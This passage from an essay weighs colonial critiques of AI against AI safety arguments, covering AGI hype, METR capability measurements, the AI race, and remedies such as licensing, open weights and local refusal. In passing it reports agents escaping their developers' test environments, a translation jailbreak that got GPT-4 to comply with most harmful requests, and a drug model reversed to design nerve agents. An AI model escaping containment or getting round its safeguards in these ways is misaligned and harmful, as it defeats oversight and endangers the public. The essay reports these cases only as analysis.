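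The same work can also look good by one standard and bad by the other. The filter that Mophat Okinyi helped build made ChatGPT safer for users, but labelling text for it harmed some of the workers.

### Is AGI a forecast or a myth?

Hao calls the belief in AGI "quasi-religious". She divides believers into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction, and says neither group can explain how its future would come about. When one boomer told her that everything would become perfect after AGI, she asked how it would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it might help the middle class, then suggested cash payments without saying which institution would make them. In her account, doomers assume that human intelligence is entirely computational, so enough data and computing power must eventually reproduce it. She says they expect machines to then overtake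 people because machines, unlike people, would communicate perfectly with each other. Hao argues that both groups conclude they should control the technology themselves.

That conclusion doesn't follow from fearing AGI, and many people with that fear reject it. The Stop AI protesters outside the Oakland courthouse, for example, wanted nobody to build AGI.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition of it, while OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender think this vagueness helps executives promise endless abundance, collect private and public money, and avoid accountability.

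The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The ideas of these movements range from enhancing human beings with technology to giving the far future heavy weight in present decisions. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*: twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements grew out of it or overlap with it. In this account, the movements share an expectation of paradise or doom and a preoccupation with IQ, and their billionaire supporters have put tens of billions of dollars behind them. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, adds that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups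 and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps their makers evade accountability.

The history is the weaker half of this argument. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label is informative, and the label does group people who founded labs with people who want to close them. The origin of an idea is also little evidence of whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, and economists use it without endorsing him.

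Gebru and Torres have a better argument about engineering, which doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry. Nobody can write a similar specification for a system that is meant to do any task, so nobody can design tests that cover all its uses. Gebru and Torres therefore want "well-scoped" systems with a defined purpose. Many safety researchers would agree that general systems are hard to test, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments are good evidence of this.

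METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures performance on specific tasks, which avoids the vagueness of "AGI". A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

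AI models are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some critics doubt the length of METR's time horizons but not their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. This changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside the companies. At an 80 per cent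 success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own research and 41 times what Google observes. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend the chart, but the OpenAI report Naam draws on also shows rapid progress. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March.

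Hao said in May 2025 that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could develop AGI. Definitions of AGI still differ, and models haven't taken over most paid work, but the claim that their capabilities are mainly hype can no longer be defended. The critique's other claim, that companies use the promise of AGI as an excuse, still holds because a credible promise can also be an excuse. OpenAI appealed to its mission when Hao asked about the Kenyan workers who helped build its content filter, and its models' progress since then doesn't make that a better explanation of the workers' pay.

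### Did fear of AI help to start the race?

Some critics say that people who feared AGI paid for the race to build it. Salon (2024) makes this case against Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worries that the race could soon cause human extinction. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which was founded in 2010 to create AGI, and he later met regularly with people at OpenAI. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

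The founders' words support the charge in OpenAI's case. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Windows Central reports that emails from Musk's lawsuit show the founders worrying that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could use AGI to become a "dictator". In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had the same worry about Musk and told him the structure he wanted could give him absolute control. Altman later said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction by AI, helped DeepMind get funding and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

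Safety-minded researchers supplied some of the technology too. Amodei and Jared Kaplan co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, and both left to found Anthropic. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about misalignment, published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for public use. The method also gave developers a new reason to hire data workers, who compared and ranked the models' answers.

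Some kind of race was likely anyway, since Google had the means to start one. Defenders of the safety-minded investors say the founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, and that leading labs with no interest in safety would have been worse. Both points are plausible, but anyone joining a race could make the same arguments.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay lasted less than a year and didn't prevent a race. Fear of AI probably had more effect on which labs raced and how early than on whether there was a race. It also gave each new lab a worse rival to point to, which Hao counts among the marks of empire.

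### People harmed now and people at risk later

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, leaves open whether they meant it, but argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the known harms either way, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. As Lennard acknowledges, AI stocks fell that month, so the theory that such warnings are meant to attract investors fits less well.

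Some people worried about AI safety have also been dismissive. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's present harms. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. Legislators and charitable foundations may behave differently, because they have to divide limited time and money between problems.

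People who expect powerful AI soon don't need to appeal to the huge number of people who might live in the future, as philosophers who prioritise the future often do. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent, most of the people at risk are already alive, including Okinyi. The size of the risk is disputed, but in that case the disagreement is much more about probabilities than about whether future generations matter.

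Even a large risk from AI wouldn't cancel what companies owe to people they have already wronged. A factory owner who has cheated a worker still owes him the wages, even if a war may kill them both next year. Paying the Sama labellers better would also have cost OpenAI far too little to slow alignment research.

### Attempts to join the two concerns

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, tried to bring the concerns together in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and was planning the first AI safety summit. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research agenda was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying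 an AI system together with the society it belongs to. For example, a team might make a model obey its operator but leave open who the operator is and what he wants, which are questions that both colonial critics and people who study AI-enabled coups want answered.

One opponent of the proposal, the investor Mike Solana, complains in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that widening the term confuses the survival of civilisation with arguments about diversity in generated pictures. His example is trivial, and his point would have been harder to accept if he had used wrongful arrests or traumatised workers instead. But he is right that a vague term causes problems. A lab could advertise progress on "safety" because its chatbot had become more polite, even though its agents still broke out of their test environments.

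To avoid arbitrary exclusions, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as safety work, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and judges each effort on its merits. Under this rule, a funder could still spend most of its money on preventing catastrophe, but would have to defend the choice by comparing how likely and how bad the harms are. The rule is less clear about harms from making AI, such as an overdrawn aquifer, because the model's behaviour doesn't cause them.

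Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) connects the harms causally. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and violations of rights leave societies divided and distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a response.

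She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a crisis might become global, but not why people could never recover from it. Her argument works better for what she calls the weaker version, in which the catastrophe is not permanent.

The theory offers colonial critics only limited support. It gives safety researchers a reason to care about present harms that could help bring down a society, such as the erosion of trust. Traumatising a few dozen labellers in Nairobi is wrong even though it will probably never contribute to such a collapse. Dispossession can also be stable. Colonial rule in India lasted for generations without the kind of collapse she describes, and its stability allowed the dispossession to continue.

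The two concerns overlap in research on languages with little training data. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into such languages, including Zulu. By trying several of them, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. OpenAI had made the model much safer in the language of its richest customers, and anyone with a translation program could exploit the gap. Testing in more languages would have protected Zulu speakers and everyone else. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* looks for overlaps of this kind, but acknowledges that the groups' different priorities have led to conflict.

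Safety researchers may also share Hao's preference for tools that assist workers over tools that replace them. She cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that automation is a choice by the people in charge, not an inevitable result of technology. But Kulveit and colleagues, who blame competition more than executives' preferences, would doubt that persuading OpenAI to build different products could be enough.

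### Four remedies by both standards

| Remedy | What it offers colonial critics | What it offers safety researchers | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower frontier training | Less new demand for data, power and sites | Time to test models and build oversight | It may preserve the present leaders' advantage |
| Licences with government evaluators | Inspection of data sources, labour and water, if the law includes them | Checks on models before release | Large firms can best afford it, and the home government gains power |
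| Released model weights | Less dependence on one foreign supplier | More outside research, but no way to recall a dangerous model | Wide access makes control harder |
| Local right to refuse data or sites | Direct control over a community's own resources | Some friction against rapid growth | Projects may move to places with weaker oversight |

Slower training would only partly serve both groups' aims. Companies could use the spare data-centre capacity to answer more users' queries, so people living nearby might notice no difference. A slowdown also wouldn't remedy past copying or low pay. Colonial critics can support a slowdown without trusting the executives who asked for it, but they would want it to cover new data centres as well as new models.

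How a halt to AI development would affect poorer countries depends on who has to stop. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised controls for decisive risks, similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to work towards disarmament but still have their weapons. The other signatories promised not to acquire any. India never signed, and Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. An AI agreement that let existing labs keep their strongest models and forbade others to catch up would invite the same complaint, even if it made an accident less likely. Giving other countries access to the models and a share in the controls would make such an agreement fairer, and probably easier to sustain.

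### Inspectors and the question of whose side they are on

A licence could be the most useful of the four remedies, because one inspection can cover several kinds of harm. Inspectors testing a lab's models for deception could also examine where the lab got its training data and what its contractors pay their workers. The proposals before Congress are mostly about dangerous models, so colonial critics would have to campaign for a licence that also covers data and labour.

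In an early trial of outside inspection, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

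Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution if the race between developers is dangerous. But it also lets a company control what the public can know about it, which Hao objects to. A law could let government evaluators see everything and report in confidence to elected representatives. Americans would then have a check on Anthropic, but Kenyans would still have to rely on American officials.

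Licensing also tends to favour incumbents. Legislators could exempt developers that use less than a certain amount of computing power, which would protect Te Hiku Media but not a new company trying to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. Safety researchers may accept fewer competitors if it slows the race, but this is a serious drawback for critics whose main complaint is that a few companies decide everything.

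Licensing by the state raises a further difficulty, because an official who can block a model can also demand favours for approving it. Hao sees the US government as an empire allied with the labs, and licensing could tie them more closely. Researchers who worry about coups have a similar reason to be careful, since a head of government might use the same officials to gain control of the strongest models. Slobodian's call for sovereign states to resist the companies doesn't remove this problem, because the state with the most power over OpenAI is the United States. Both sides should want evaluators who answer to courts and legislatures as well as to the president, and some role for foreign governments.

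### Releasing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Chile could keep using a downloaded model after a dispute with the United States, and Chilean engineers could adapt it. Independent researchers could study it without the developer's permission. This reduces dependence on the developer, but not on chip makers.

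However, releasing a model's weights doesn't settle the complaint that AI developers take people's data. OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, its speech recognition model, but Te Hiku still objected to the company's use of Māori recordings. Free access also helped a small broadcaster like Te Hiku less than it helped large companies, which could make more use of the model.

Safety researchers disagree among themselves about whether developers should publish model weights. Publishing them makes it harder for a few executives to keep the best models to themselves, but users can train away a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. These risks grow as models become more capable. A reasonable compromise is to release models only after tests show that they would add little to what criminals can already do, and to give outside researchers and several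 governments supervised access to stronger ones. Under that arrangement, Chile would own an older model outright but would still have to buy access to the newest.

### Refusing data and sites

Hao relies most on refusal. She told Hendrix that she used to recommend federal regulation, but that American politics had shown people could not count on leadership from the top. She now describes data, labour, land, energy and water as "sites of democratic contestation", and she includes schools and hospitals because companies need places to deploy their products. Her examples of refusal include the Hollywood writers' strike and artists who invisibly alter their pictures so that models trained on them perform worse.

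If enough communities refused data centers, frontier training would slow down, which many safety researchers want. But a single refusal often just moves the project elsewhere. A company that can't build in Chile may build in a Gulf monarchy, where residents can't easily object and an authoritarian government gains influence over the hardware. Local refusals would therefore be more effective if many countries shared minimum rules.

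A community's right to refuse also covers only the resources it controls. The people of Cerrillos can stop a data centre from using their aquifer, but that doesn't protect them from a misaligned model trained in Texas. Safety therefore needs some central authority. However, a government could use that authority's emergency powers to override local objections, for instance by declaring a data centre vital to national security. A law would avoid at least this conflict if it let evaluators block a model but gave nobody the power to force a data centre on an unwilling town.

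### Hao's case for small, local systems

Hao opposes what she calls the "scale-at-all-costs" approach, not AI as such. She would prefer a larger number of small models, each trained on carefully chosen data for a particular task, and suggests using them to bring more renewable energy into power grids and to discover drugs. Her example of how to proceed is Te Hiku, which asked its community before building anything. In August 2026 she told The Caravan, an Indian magazine, that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local", a quotation that appears in the headline of Mahale's *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability*.

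This is close to what Gebru and Torres mean by a well-scoped system, and it has clear attractions for safety researchers. A speech recogniser can't plan a coup or hack the computers that contain it. Its makers can test it against a definite standard, and the people who supplied the data can tell whether it does what they agreed to.

Small, specialised models of the kind Hao recommends can still be dangerous. In 2022 a small American company reversed the aim of one such model, which it used for drug discovery, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours the model generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX, though making such substances is much harder than designing them.

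Local systems also would not do what many people now use frontier models for. A Kenyan clinic could have a small model for reading X-rays, but GPT-4o could comment on almost any patient who came in. Someone in Nairobi who wants a general assistant in Swahili may reasonably prefer a good foreign one to none. Hao's proposal gives a community a way to get useful AI on its own terms, but Te Hiku's success does not reduce the risk from larger models as long as OpenAI and Anthropic keep training them. Frontier models still need rules that no single community can make.
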